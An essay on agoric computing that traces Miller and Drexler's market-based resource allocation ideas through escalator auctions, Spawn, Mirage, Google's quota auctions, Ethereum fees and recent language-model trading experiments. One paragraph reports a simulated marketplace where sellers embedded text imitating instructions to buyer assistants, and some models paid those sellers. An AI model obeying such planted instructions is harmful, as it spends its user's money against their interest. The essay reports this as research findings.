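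Such a scheme needs three prices for two processors, one for each and one for the pair. It needs 1,023 prices for ten items and more than a billion for thirty. In *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices* (2006), Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved that if buyers can value combinations of items in any way at all, every method that guarantees the best allocation must reveal a set of prices of this kind, and the communication grows exponentially with the number of items. Even a method that only guarantees more value than selling everything as a single bundle requires exponential communication.

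This result doesn't favour central planning, because a planner would have to collect just as much information. But it does limit the claim that prices pass on only a little information. The two VAX machines are a favourable case because each job uses only one machine, and in such problems a separate price for each machine can always support the best assignment. Real programs may also need less communication than the worst case. Nisan and Segal found that when the items are identical, as blocks of memory nearly are, traders can come close to the best allocation with far less communication than they would need to find it exactly.

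Another question is whether simple programs could find good prices. Miller and Drexler cited Vernon Smith's laboratory markets, in which people traded abstract tokens only by making and accepting bids, without knowing what the tokens were worth to anyone else. Prices quickly settled near the levels that economic theory predicts. Spencer Star got comparable results with software traders that followed simple rules. These results are encouraging for markets in identical goods, but they do little to solve the problem of combinations.

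### Whose money counts

Under the fourth premise, programs can use profit as a guide. In the bracket example, the stress-analysis program spends 8 cents and charges 11. If prices reflect costs, other users would have got about 8 cents of value from the same resources, and the customer values the analysis at 11 cents or more. The program therefore adds at least 3 cents of value, and its author can tell this from the program's own accounts. *Markets and Computation* calls this a simple, local decision rule.

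The rule works well only when prices reflect costs. The steel database spends 1 cent on each answer but charges 2 cents because it adds a royalty. A program that would gain 1.5 cents from an answer won't buy it, even though supplying it would cost only 1 cent. The royalty may be necessary to get the database written, but it makes the price a poor measure of what one more answer costs.

Budgets cause a deeper problem. Adding 9 and 10 to get 19 treats a cent as equally important whoever pays it. Suppose the simulation belongs to a student who has only 2 cents. She can't pay the 3 cents that would persuade the theorem prover's owner to move, so her small budget limits the total, however much her work matters. A rich owner could outbid her for something trivial. Hayek acknowledged that a market does not generally satisfy the ends most people consider more important before the less important ones.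 He didn't think it should, because he saw no single ranking of ends that everyone shared.

An organization has such a ranking, at least roughly, and can express it through budgets, as Sutherland's token scheme did. Somebody at the centre still had to judge how important each user was, but users decided which hours were worth bidding for, so nobody had to judge every job. This seems a good answer inside a university or company. Nobody hands out budgets among strangers on an open network, so under the fourth premise profitable programs serve people in proportion to what they are able and willing to pay.

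### How large is large enough?

Miller and Drexler gave no figure for how large a system must be before prices work better than fixed rules. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that firms exist because trading has costs, and for the same reason Miller and Drexler expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Size may matter less than their conclusion suggests. A large network with one owner and steady work could do well under central rules, while a much smaller one might need prices if its users don't trust each other and their needs change hourly. Hayek had written in 1945 that economic problems arise only because things change.

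Experiments could help locate the boundary. Hayek believed that nobody could verify the benefits of competition in the cases that matter, because an observer who already knew what competition would discover would not need it. Computing is a partial exception, because an operator can run the same jobs twice, once under an auction and once under fixed rules, and compare the results.

*High-Tech Hayekians* (1990), by Don Lavoie, Howard Baetjer and William Tulloh, introduced the work of Miller, Drexler and their circle to other economists. Lavoie had already written a history of the debate between Mises and Lange that sided with Mises. The three thought that programmers could borrow ideas about markets and that economists could use trading programs to study how markets develop. Their article proposed research and did not report results, and they already shared Hayek's view of markets, so it is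 better evidence that the idea appealed to such economists than that it was correct.

A fair trial would need real owners spending budgets they cared about. Old computer centre records show how much time and memory each job used, but rarely what its owner would have given up to run it sooner.

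## When trading costs more than it saves

Finding out which program would pay most for processor time uses some processor time itself, because programs have to send and compare bids and something has to keep the accounts. Miller and Drexler therefore never proposed that every part of every program should trade. In *Markets and Computation* they accepted that small programs would usually do better under central direction, and they tried to work out what determines how large a program must be for trading to be worthwhile.

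### Firms inside the machine

The 1988 proposal starts from Coase's 1937 question of why firms exist. If prices always coordinated work better than managers do, freelancers trading with each other would outcompete every company. Coase's answer was that trading has costs. A buyer has to find a seller, agree on terms, keep accounts and watch for cheating. An employee who needs a part can fetch it from the storeroom without haggling or an invoice, and her colleagues have some interest in her success.

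Miller and Drexler's islands of central direction are the software version of such firms. Programs grouped in an island avoid the cost of trading with each other. The group also trades with outsiders in larger amounts, so the fixed cost of each trade is a smaller share of the total.

Suppose that a trade costs a fixed amount c, and that trading improves the use of resources by a fraction g of the value of the work, v. Trading pays when gv is greater than c, or

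v > c / g.

Miller and Drexler distinguished accounting, which records what each object uses, from negotiation, which costs more. They gave no figures, but suppose accounting costs 0.01 cents per job and improves the use of resources by 5%, and negotiation costs another 0.2 cents and adds another 10%. Accounting then saves more than it costs on jobs worth more than 0.2 cents, and negotiation does so on jobs worth more than 2 cents.

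| Value of the job | Net gain from accounting | Further net gain from negotiation | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | −0.005 cents | −0.19 cents | Neither |
| 1 cent | 0.04 cents | −0.1 cents | Accounting only |
| 10 cents | 0.49 cents | 0.8 cents | Both |

A hundred objects that each do a job worth 0.1 cents would spend 21 cents on accounts and negotiation to sell 10 cents' worth of work. If they form a group and sell the work as one job, they spend 0.21 cents in total. They lose any gains from trading among themselves, but for jobs this small, those trades would have cost far more than they saved.

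The result depends heavily on g, which nobody had measured. If negotiation improves the outcome by only 1%, it is worthwhile only for jobs worth more than 20 cents. Cheaper computers don't necessarily make trading worthwhile for smaller jobs, because the cost of a trade inside a machine is mostly computing and falls along with the cost of the work. If a negotiation takes 20,000 instructions and saves a tenth of the work, the job has to be longer than 200,000 instructions, whatever an instruction costs. Trading becomes worthwhile for more jobs if people run bigger ones, or if someone finds a cheaper way to trade.

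### Cheaper ways to trade

Miller and Drexler proposed to lower the cost of trading mainly through business agents, programs that handle prices, bids and the choice of suppliers for simpler objects. Many objects can share one agent. If an agent costs 50 cents a day to run and serves a thousand objects, each pays a twentieth of a cent a day.

The proposal's most detailed example concerns lookup tables, which programs use to find a stored item by its name. A programmer can build one in several ways that differ in speed and memory use, and the best choice depends on how the program will use the table. Normally the programmer chooses once and writes that choice into the code. Under the proposal, the program would request a table from an agent, which might first supply a trial version that records how the program uses it. Once the pattern was clear, the agent could switch to a better kind without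 disturbing the program. If someone later invented a better table, its seller could pay agents to test it, and existing programs could start using it.

An object also has to choose its agent, and it could leave that to another agent that specialises in choosing agents. Miller and Drexler avoided an endless chain of such agents by giving each new object a fixed chooser when it is created. People would make these first choices, and competition would gradually eliminate objects with bad choosers. That seems workable, though an agent that charges sellers for tests may come to favour those who pay most, and a simple object would have difficulty noticing.

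Charging at random moments also reduces overhead. *Incentive Engineering* describes a simple scheduler that buys processor time in bulk and shares it among many tiny processes. Keeping an exact account for each process would add too much overhead, so the scheduler checks at random moments which process is running and charges only that one.

Suppose that processor time costs 1 cent per second and the scheduler checks once a second on average, each time charging 1 cent to whichever process is running. A process that runs a thousand times for 5 milliseconds each uses 5 seconds, so it should pay about 5 cents. About 995 of those runs cost it nothing and need no bookkeeping, but its bill could easily be 3 cents or 7. If it does a hundred times as much work, the expected bill is 5 dollars and the typical error is about 22 cents, or less than 5%. The checks have to come at unpredictable times, because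 a process that could predict the next one could arrange to be idle. The method also assumes that the sums are small enough that nobody minds being charged too much or too little by chance.

Terry Stanley suggested a way to avoid even this much accounting during busy hours. By day, the programs would do their work and collect only rough statistics. At night, when processor time is cheap, they would simulate the day's work with full accounting at daytime prices. If the simulation showed that a different lookup table would have been cheaper, they would use it the next day. This works only if the next day's work is similar. It also suits programs with one owner better than programs owned by strangers, who need to settle real bills and might not accept a simulation as proof of what they owe.

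Miller and Drexler also thought that a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, could merge separately owned components and remove the accounts between them, in effect making them a firm. If two components earn 3 cents and 2 cents on a job and merging them saves 1 cent, the compiler can split the saving so that both owners earn more than before.

### Trust between strangers

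The cost of dealing with strangers includes both negotiating and finding out whether the seller will deliver. Malone hoped to avoid the second cost by writing honest programs, but Miller and Drexler warned that programs that evolve under no constraint except market success may come to exploit others because it is profitable, even if no author is dishonest.

A dishonest competitor of the steel database could make up its answers and save the cent of machine time that each real one costs. A list of known cheats won't protect buyers if new identities are easy to get, because a cheat can return under another name. *Markets and Computation* therefore relies on positive reputation, where buyers deal only with sellers they have reason to trust. A new name then gains a cheat nothing, as long as the system prevents him from using somebody else's.

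An honest newcomer has no record for buyers to judge, so the proposal includes bonds. Suppose that a seller forfeits its whole bond if a buyer proves an answer false, that buyers catch one false answer in a hundred, and that each false answer saves the seller 1 cent. Each false answer then costs the seller a hundredth of the bond on average, so the bond must be more than 1 dollar to make cheating unprofitable. That is a lot of money to tie up to sell answers at 2 cents each. If buyers caught one false answer in ten, the bond would only have to be more than 10 cents.

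Reputation services could improve the odds of catching a cheat. Miller and Drexler imagined programs that buy from sellers anonymously, as restaurant critics do, and sell their findings. A seller that can't tell these critics from ordinary customers has to treat everyone well. But the services add to the cost of trading, and established sellers can spread that cost over many more sales than newcomers can. A good reputation can also mislead buyers if its owner sells it, or plans to leave the market and cheats customers first.

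### Traders with very little intelligence

Miller and Drexler raised the objection that people are intelligent, so the success of human markets doesn't show that simple programs could trade. They answered it with Vernon Smith's laboratory markets. Smith used the double auction, in which buyers and sellers both make offers and anyone can accept the best offer from the other side. In one of his 1962 experiments, the typical gap between actual prices and the price at which supply equals demand fell from 11.8% in the first round to 3.5% in the fifth, according to *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026).

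Smith's traders were people, who could learn from one round to the next, so Spencer Star's trading programs were better evidence for Miller and Drexler's purpose. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder went much further, using programs that made bids and offers at random and learned nothing. The only restriction was that the programs could not trade at a loss, so a buyer that valued something at 100 might bid any amount up to 100. With this restriction the programs together obtained close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, and without it considerably less.

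A small market that Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, later set up for language models helps to explain this. Four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible gain is 120, from three trades:

(100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120.

The third trade adds only 5, so traders who miss it still get 96% of the total. Prices don't affect the total, because any extra a buyer pays goes to the seller. Random traders can therefore score well as long as the buyers who value the good most and the sellers with the lowest costs usually trade. The ban on losses makes this likely, since a buyer who values the good at 100 can make many bids that a buyer who values it at 50 cannot.

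Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten objected in 1997 that prices in such markets settle near the competitive level only under special conditions, such as when the supply and demand curves roughly mirror each other. Otherwise, the traders need some ability to learn. This matters for an agoric system because other programs would use the prices to decide what to keep in memory or which machine to use, and a market can distribute goods well while its prices are still a poor guide for those decisions.

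### Language models as traders

Language models can do far more than Star's programs, but they don't reliably trade better. Struski and colleagues repeated Smith's experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all run by the same model. Each trader knew only its own value or cost and the history of offers. The competitive price was 2 dollars, and each of the five rounds allowed up to 300 turns. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

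| Traders | Share of possible gains, round 1 | Share of possible gains, round 5 | Typical distance from competitive price, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 15.6% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | not given | not given | 3.5% |

The smallest model did best, though Struski and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of size. GPT-5.4 often improved its offers one cent at a time without ever reaching a deal. A random trader would sometimes have closed the gap between offers by chance. Each one-cent step also required running a large language model, so this kind of haggling could be worth the expense only for fairly valuable goods.

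The gains from trade also depend on the market's rules. Chupilkin gave four models the same values, costs and instructions and changed only how they traded. In a call market, where everyone submits a sealed offer and a fixed rule matches the offers, the models obtained 88.6% of the possible gains on average. They obtained 71.5% in a double auction and 56.4% when he paired them at random to bargain. Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained 100% in the call market but 35.2% in the double auction. The market was tiny, and each trader got only one turn per period in the double auction, so the percentages may not hold in other markets. But the pattern supports the 1988 approach of giving simple programs a default way to bid and leaving the matching to an auction.

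In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub simulated households that sell electricity to each other. Their language-model traders traded more in the early rounds than simpler programs that had to learn by trial and error. But when every trader used the same model, sellers gradually pushed prices above the level game theory predicts. Language models may therefore make it easier to start trading but lead to less competitive prices.

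Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is closer to the market Miller and Drexler had in mind, since its programs have to find each other and talk before they trade. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who wanted, for example, a Mexican meal at a place with live music. Each customer's assistant program searched for restaurants, questioned the restaurants' programs and paid for an order. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Results were worse when the assistants had to search for themselves.

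When the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they could see. They also accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. Taking the first acceptable offer can be sensible when further searching isn't worth the effort, but these assistants had instructions to find the lowest price. If real assistants behaved like this, a restaurant would gain more from replying quickly than from charging less.

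Bansal and colleagues also let restaurants lie in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards, and others included text that imitated instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent money to the restaurants that used them. The simulated market had no lasting reputations or bonds, so it didn't test the remedies proposed in 1988. The results do show why a buyer needs a record that the seller can't write. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

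### Why nobody had built one by 1988

Nobody had yet built a computational market, and Miller and Drexler took this seriously as possible evidence against the idea. They attributed it partly to the lack of a pressing need and to the academic habit of rewarding useful software with reputation. They also argued that accounts and negotiation added too much overhead to small systems, which lacked the minimum complexity, or the trusted agents, that a robust trader needs.

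The argument from academic culture no longer works, because businesses now use the networks too. The argument from need is still plausible, but it is a problem for the proposal. If the tools that let small teams manage without markets keep improving, centrally directed systems can keep growing and the need for markets may never become pressing. Miller and Drexler expected automatic programming to change this, because the first programs that wrote software would have little ability to plan and would need help coordinating their work. Language models now write software, but a company that runs many of them can still coordinate them by giving orders.

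The argument from overhead holds up best. Bansal and colleagues mention a Google protocol that lets software agents make payments, developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal. So there is now some commercial demand for programs that buy from strangers. But the purchases in their experiments are meals and building work. A plate of flautas costs 10.99 dollars, about 550 times as much as an answer from the steel database. At that price it can be reasonable to pay for a conversation about the purchase, which would be absurd for a slice of processor time.

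## Auctioning processor time

A slice of processor time lasts a small fraction of a second and is worth very little, so a market for it must take almost no effort to run. A program also needs the processor to do anything, including bid, so it cannot bid for processor time while it is waiting for some. Markets in meals and building work don't have this problem.

### Bidders that are asleep

The simplest scheduler is a queue, where each program joins the end and the processor runs whichever is at the front. Every program eventually gets a turn, but urgent jobs get no priority over trivial ones. An obvious alternative is to let programs bid and to run the highest bidder first.

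If a program bids 5 units for processor time and the price stays at 8, the program never runs, so it never raises its bid. Drexler and Miller compared this to auctioning "wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd".

The problem rules out most familiar auctions, at least in their simple forms. In an English auction, the kind common in art sales, bidders raise the price until only one is left. In a Dutch auction, the seller lowers the price until someone accepts it. Both need bidders who are awake, as does the double auction that Vernon Smith used. A sealed bid can wait in a queue while its owner sleeps, but its amount doesn't change. Drexler and Miller therefore started with sealed bids and made them rise automatically.

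Drexler and Miller chose a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If winners paid their own bids, each program would do best to guess the next-highest bid and offer slightly more, and Drexler and Miller saw no use in this guessing. Suppose a slice is worth 12 units to a program and the best rival bid is 7. The program pays 7 whether it bids 8, 12 or 20. If the best rival bid is 15, a bid of 12 loses, but winning would have meant paying 15 for a slice worth 12. Bidding the true value is therefore the best choice whatever the others bid, provided that there is only one auction to consider.

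### How the escalators work

Drexler and Miller asked readers to imagine an auction house full of escalators, "admittedly a strange image". Each escalator raises the bids on it at its own rate, except for one that stands still and holds fixed bids. A process chooses an escalator and an initial bid, which determines how high up it gets on. A house rule limits how high the initial bid can be. The bid at any later moment is

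initial bid + rate of rise × time spent waiting.

The auction house doesn't have to update every bid, because all the bids on one escalator rise at the same rate and their order never changes. It records only the time at which each bid would have been zero. If a process starts at 20 on an escalator that rises by 5 per slice, the house records a time four slices earlier. To find the winner, it compares only the highest bid on each escalator.

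When a process places a bid, it gives the auction house access to an expense account, and the house immediately withdraws enough to cover the maximum cost of handling the bid. The process therefore pays for this work even if its bid never wins. Without this charge, anyone could fill the escalators for free with bids that had no chance of winning.

At the start of each slice, the house compares the top bids. The table shows one such moment, with invented figures.

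| Escalator | Top bid | Bid behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 40 | 25 |
| Rises by 1 per slice | 118 | 117 |
| Rises by 2 per slice | 116 | 112 |
| Rises by 5 per slice | 95 | 90 |

The bid of 118 wins. The next bid on the same escalator, 117, then moves to the top. The second-highest bid is therefore 117, not 116, and the winner pays that amount.

If the winner's account holds only 80 units, it cannot cover the bid of 118. The auction house then removes the bid from its escalator without running the process and enters a new bid of 80, the whole balance, on the fixed escalator. The process will run only if the price falls to 80. The account must cover the full bid, even though the process would have paid slightly less.

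A process can sleep for a while by starting with a negative bid. An initial bid of −50 on the fastest escalator in the table keeps it waiting for at least ten slices. The design also includes two idle processes that always bid zero, so there is always a bidder and no slice sells at a negative price.

### Who pays for the bids

A program normally bids with money from the expense account that arrived with the request. The stress-analysis program therefore bids from the engineer's account, and its author doesn't have to write any code to handle prices.

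The weakness of this arrangement is that one program chooses the bid and another pays for it. The default in *Incentive Engineering* is a bid of zero on the fastest escalator, whatever the current price. The engineer might have been happy to wait ten minutes for a cheaper answer, but the analysis program doesn't have that information. She can limit the account, at the risk of stopping the work halfway. Her drawing program can also send a shadow account, which passes each charge through to the real account and keeps a running total. She can use the total to see what the job cost and to compare suppliers next time, but not to find out what the same job would have cost on a slower escalator.

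The auction also has to guarantee that any process with enough money eventually runs. Drexler and Miller argue that it does, mainly because owners can profit by adding processors if the price of processor time stays high. The price therefore cannot rise without limit, and any bid that keeps rising will eventually reach it.

Where much of the demand ignores prices, they relied instead on the limit on initial bids. Suppose the limit is 100 and the fastest escalator rises by 5 per slice. A bid that starts at zero on this escalator passes 100 after about 20 slices. From then on, no new bid can start above it, and none can overtake it because no escalator rises faster. Only a finite number of bids are already ahead of it, so it must eventually win. The argument fails for bids on slower escalators, because newer bids that rise faster might keep overtaking them.

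The limit also delays urgent work. If the price is 120, an urgent job has to start at 100 on the fastest escalator and wait four slices. Drexler and Miller left open how to choose the limit, how many escalators to provide, and how fast they should rise.

### What sixty bids do to the price

Suppose that 60 processes share a processor, and each places a new bid of zero whenever it has run. Thirty of them use an escalator that rises by 1 unit per slice, 20 use one that rises by 2, and 10 use one that rises by 5. During each slice, the bids rise by a total of

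30 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 10 × 5 = 120.

The house sells one slice in that time and removes the winning bid. For the total of all waiting bids to stay steady, that bid must be about 120. With this many bids, the second-highest is nearly as high as the highest, so the price is also close to 120. A bid that rises by 1 per slice takes 120 slices to reach 120, and one that rises by 5 takes 24.

| Processes | Rise per slice | Slices from one turn to the next | Group's share of the time |
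|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 120 | 25% |
| 20 | 2 | 60 | 33% |
| 10 | 5 | 24 | 42% |

Every process pays about 120 per slice, and those on faster escalators buy more slices. But a faster escalator raises the cost of a slice when the price fluctuates, because its bid may meet the price at the top of a brief peak. A slower bid usually reaches the price after it has dropped again.

Now suppose that all 60 processes follow the default and use the fastest escalator. The price is 60 × 5 = 300, and each process runs once every 60 slices. A round-robin scheduler would produce the same schedule, but here each process pays for its slices. If the escalator rose by 10 instead of 5, the price would be 600 and the schedule would be the same. The price depends only on the length of the queue and the speed of the escalator, so it doesn't reflect the value of anyone's work.

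*Incentive Engineering* acknowledges that default bidders reproduce round-robin scheduling. Drexler and Miller relied on more advanced programs to delay or abandon work that cost more than it was worth. For example, the owner of a nightly backup worth 100 units per slice can enter a fixed bid of 100, which loses while the price is 120. When the ten fastest bidders finish for the day, the price falls to 70 and the backup runs.

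Machine owners can respond as well. If 120 units is more than a slice costs to supply, somebody will add a second processor. The same 60 bids then buy two slices at a time, and the price falls to about 60 units. The 1988 market therefore needs only some of its buyers or sellers to pay attention to prices.

### Waiting, false bids and bundles

The argument for honest bidding in a second-price auction applies to a single sale, but a processor's owner sells another slice moments later. Suppose again that a slice is worth 12 units to a program. The best rival bid is 10 now and will be 4 in the next auction. If the program wins now, it gains 2, and if it waits, it gains 8. So a program that expected this would bid at most 4 in the first auction. Its bid would depend on a guess about future competition, and the second-price rule was supposed to make such guessing unnecessary.

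Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues (2005), in *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator*, describe this problem and a possible remedy. The auction could track what a winner would have paid in each later auction during the time the winner was prepared to wait, and charge the lowest of these prices. In the example, the program could safely bid 12 at once and would pay 4. But the seller would have to track many hypothetical sales.

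Waiting for a lower price isn't always harmful, since a changing price should encourage programs to delay jobs that can wait until a quiet period. The escalators involve a different compromise. A rising bid mostly reflects how long a program has waited and which escalator it chose, so only bids on the fixed escalator directly show how much a program values processor time.

Second-price auctions are also vulnerable to false bids. Suppose the two highest bids are 12 and 7. The seller's auction house can see both, so it could invent a bid of 11 and charge the winner 11 instead of 7. The winner can't easily detect this because the bids are sealed. If buyers suspect it, they will bid less than their true values, and the advantage of the second-price rule disappears. Competition between sellers would help, because buyers could leave a house that always charges them nearly their whole bid.

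Rival buyers could cause the same trouble. Drexler and Miller wanted to prevent any process from forcing a high price on a competitor while avoiding that price itself. But in the procedure they describe, the auction house checks whether an account can cover a bid only when the bid reaches the top. A rival could bid from an empty account and raise other programs' prices until its own bid reached the top. The handling charge makes this slightly expensive, and also checking the second-highest bidder's account would make it harder.

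More basically, a slice of processor time is rarely useful alone. A program whose data is not in memory may spend its whole slice waiting for the disk. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues point out in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that memory is worthless without some processor time, and that buyers often can't predict how much of either a job will need. A buyer who bids for too little may win something useless, but bidding for too much makes losing more likely. The escalator auction sells one slice at a time. Drexler and Miller suggested extending it to sell blocks of slices, but they didn't explain how a program could buy time and memory together.

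### From a paper auction to idle workstations

Sutherland (1968), in *A futures market in computer time*, described the auction whose token rules Miller and Drexler later criticised. Users bid by hand for time on a PDP-1, a computer that served one person at a time. The price could change with demand, and the auction avoided the regular swings in use that often occurred when users had monthly budgets. This is encouraging evidence for budgets and bidding, but the sleeping-bidder problem never arose because the bidders were people, who could come back and raise a bid.

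The first close test of the 1988 ideas came from Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, where Miller had worked. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built *Spawn*, a system that sold time on idle workstations. Each workstation held a sealed-bid, second-price auction for its next slice of processor time, and the winner had the machine to itself. A running program could stay on if it paid the current price. Large jobs could split into smaller tasks, each with a share of the original job's income, and spread to more machines when prices were low.

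Most of the experiments used simulations that repeat a random calculation many times, because they are easy to divide among machines. On six workstations, money entered the market at 6 cents per second, so each machine's price should have been 1 cent per second. The actual price averaged 0.98 cents and typically varied by about 13%. Time on machines that were 1.4 times as fast for the job sold for about 1.7 times as much. Programs also received time roughly in proportion to their incomes. In a simulated network of 64 machines, three programs with incomes in the ratio 3:2:1 got time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1.

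These results support the claim that a few simple bidders can produce a meaningful price. They are weaker evidence on whether the auction would work for ordinary scheduling, because Spawn's slices usually lasted 60 seconds, thousands of times longer than a typical scheduler's. The system's overhead was 10.3% with 60-second slices and 7.6% with 120-second slices. If part of the overhead is a fixed amount of time per slice, these figures imply that it is about 3 seconds. Much of the overhead came from keeping detailed logs and loading programs from a single file server, so a better design could reduce it greatly. However, the overhead per slice would have to fall by a factor of more than a thousand to suit slices of a hundredth of a second.

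Waldspurger and colleagues also tested rising bids like those the escalators use. Three bidders had incomes of 3, 2 and 1 dollars per auction, and their bids grew as the money came in. The average price was 6 dollars, the sum of the three incomes, as the 1988 formula predicts. But individual prices ranged from 3 to 8 dollars, and the bidders won in the ratio 3.43:2:1 instead of 3:2:1. The order in which the auction broke ties also affected how much prices varied.

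This test was harsher than the case Drexler and Miller had analysed, since their formula assumes many bids close together. Its rule was also slightly different. An average price of 6 dollars means the bidders spent their whole income, so a winner that paid less than its bid must have kept the difference, whereas a default bidder in the 1988 design starts again from zero. With only three bidders that start again from zero, the second-highest bid would often be far below the highest, and the average price would be less than the sum of the rates.

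Waldspurger and colleagues concluded that if the auction only produces shares close to the ratio of the bidders' incomes, the system might as well divide the processor in that ratio directly and set the price to the sum of the rates. In the example with 60 processes, each process whose bid rises by 5 would get 5/120 of the time. This avoids the swings in price and the work of handling bids.

Direct sharing still needs some way to decide each program's rate. In *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, Lai simulated ten users who gave their tasks weights and received processor time in proportion. When users weighted their tasks honestly, the most valuable tasks finished on time even on a busy machine. If users could claim the highest weight for every task, the benefit fell to zero once the machine was overloaded, because the processor spread its time over tasks that all missed their deadlines.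 Lai then gave each user an income of one credit per second to save or spend on more shares. Users who spent most on their most valuable tasks did about as well as the honest ones.

Lai programmed the users to budget in this way, so the simulation doesn't show that real people would. It does suggest that a limited budget matters more than an auction. Users have a reason to save their money for important work even if the system divides the processor by a simple formula.

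### How researchers gamed Mirage

Mirage auctioned time on 148 small wireless sensors at Intel Research, which outside research groups used for experiments. Users paid in a virtual currency, and hourly auctions sold time up to three days ahead. A user could bid for a combination, such as any 32 sensors for eight hours within the next two days. In four months, 11 research projects placed 322 bids and received 312,148 sensor-hours.

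Ng and colleagues found that users' bids per sensor-hour varied by a factor of more than ten thousand, and that prices rose steeply before conference deadlines. This supports the 1988 claim that fixed rules fail to account for important differences in urgency. It doesn't prove that the auction did better, because nobody ran the same jobs under a simpler scheduler, and users' bids depended on tactics as well as need.

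The users found several ways to get more for their money. Mirage at first showed everyone the outstanding bids, and winners paid what they had bid, so some people bid 1 or 2 units when they saw no competition. Most bid once and perhaps changed the bid once more, instead of raising it when a rival appeared as theory predicted, so a user who needed the sensors less could still win. A second-price rule with sealed bids might have prevented much of this.

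It wouldn't have prevented the next trick, which was to get time sooner by asking for less of it. Before one deadline, users had booked all the sensors for the full three days, and new time came on sale only one hour at a time. Someone who wanted 32 hours had to wait until 32 new hours had accumulated, but someone who asked for 16 could buy them first, even with a much lower bid. Others then asked for even less, and winning bids shrank to two hours, too short for some experiments. The operators lengthened the period on sale so that bids for 16 and 32 hours would get their first chance at the same time, and hid the bids.

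The users soon found a weakness in the new rules. The auction ranked bids by price per sensor-hour and, in that order, accepted each bid that still fitted. On 2 April 2005, one user offered 1,590 units to use all 97 sensors of one type for 32 hours, or about 0.51 per sensor-hour. Another user wanted the same 97 sensors for four hours and split the request into three bids.

| Bid | Sensors | Hours | Price per sensor-hour |
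|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 40 | 4 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 24 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 33 | 4 | 0.01 |

The first of the user's three bids beat the rival's 0.51 and won 40 of the 97 sensors. Everyone else had bid for all 97, so their bids could no longer be filled, and the user's two low bids won the rest. The user paid 136 units in total, about 0.35 per sensor-hour, and displaced someone who had offered considerably more.

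Winners in Mirage paid their own bids, so it did not directly test the second-price rule. But the last two tricks depended on how it sold blocks of time and combinations of sensors, and an escalator auction that sold blocks could have similar weaknesses. Some auctions make honest bidding the best policy and always find the best combination of winners, but Ng and colleagues rejected them as too slow to compute and proposed approximate methods and extra rules instead. In Mirage, a human operator also had to notice and respond to each trick, which would be much harder if programs discovered new ones every second.

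### Google's auction for quotas

*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes experimental auctions that Google had held over the previous several months. Google sold quotas, which are long-term rights to use processors, memory and disk space in particular groups of machines. Engineering teams received budgets and could buy from the company or trade with each other. A team could ask for a bundle of resources and list several locations that would suit it equally well.

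The system set prices with a simulated clock auction. It started with low prices and calculated what each team would buy. If teams wanted more of a resource than was available, the system raised that resource's price and calculated again. Suppose 100 processors are for sale in one place, and teams want 130 of them at a price of 10, 115 at 11 and 98 at 12. The auction stops at 12 and leaves two processors unsold, because each team gets its whole bundle or nothing. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the calculation took a few minutes. The auction found prices that no winner considered too high, but it didn't try to find the most valuable set of winners.

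After six auctions, some teams had sold quota in crowded places at high prices and moved to emptier ones. Others paid a large premium to stay because moving their software would have been expensive. This is good evidence that Hayek's argument holds inside a single company, because headquarters didn't know what each team's move would cost, and the prices let the teams decide for themselves whether to move.

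Bidders also learned, and over the last three auctions the typical gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.92% to 0.25% and then to 0.09%. But the average gap rose from 6% to 21% before falling to 2%, because a few people made extreme offers, expecting competition to produce a fair price anyway. Some teams tried to profit by buying in one auction and selling in a later one, and Google changed its budgeting to discourage hoarding.

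The company also guided the market by setting starting prices according to how full each group of machines was, so much of the movement towards emptier machines was what it had intended. Stokely and colleagues report better use of the machines but do not compare the auction with a good central plan. An ordinary scheduler still decided from moment to moment which program ran, which was the task the escalators were originally meant to do.

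### Posted prices in place of bids

Ethereum is closer to the open system that Miller and Drexler had in mind. Strangers pay to run programs on it and compete for limited space in each block, the batch of transactions that the network processes together. Until August 2021, users bid for this space and paid what they bid, so they had to guess how much others would offer. Ethereum then replaced most of this bidding with a posted price, called the base fee.

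The network calculates the base fee from how full the previous block was. Each block has a target size and can hold up to twice that amount. A block on target leaves the fee unchanged. A full block raises it by an eighth and an empty one lowers it by the same fraction, so a fee of 40 units becomes 45 or 35. Six full blocks in a row, which took little more than a minute in 2021, roughly double it. Unlike the escalators, which raise waiting bids until they meet the price, Ethereum changes the price and leaves the bids unchanged.

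Users state the most they are willing to pay and can add a tip for the block's assembler. As long as blocks have room, users don't need to guess what others are offering. When demand rises suddenly and blocks fill up, the tips become competing bids again. The network destroys the base fee, so the assembler doesn't receive it. In a second-price auction, the assembler could add fake transactions to raise the price that others pay. Under the new rule, earlier blocks have already determined the base fee, and adding fake transactions would cost the assembler money.

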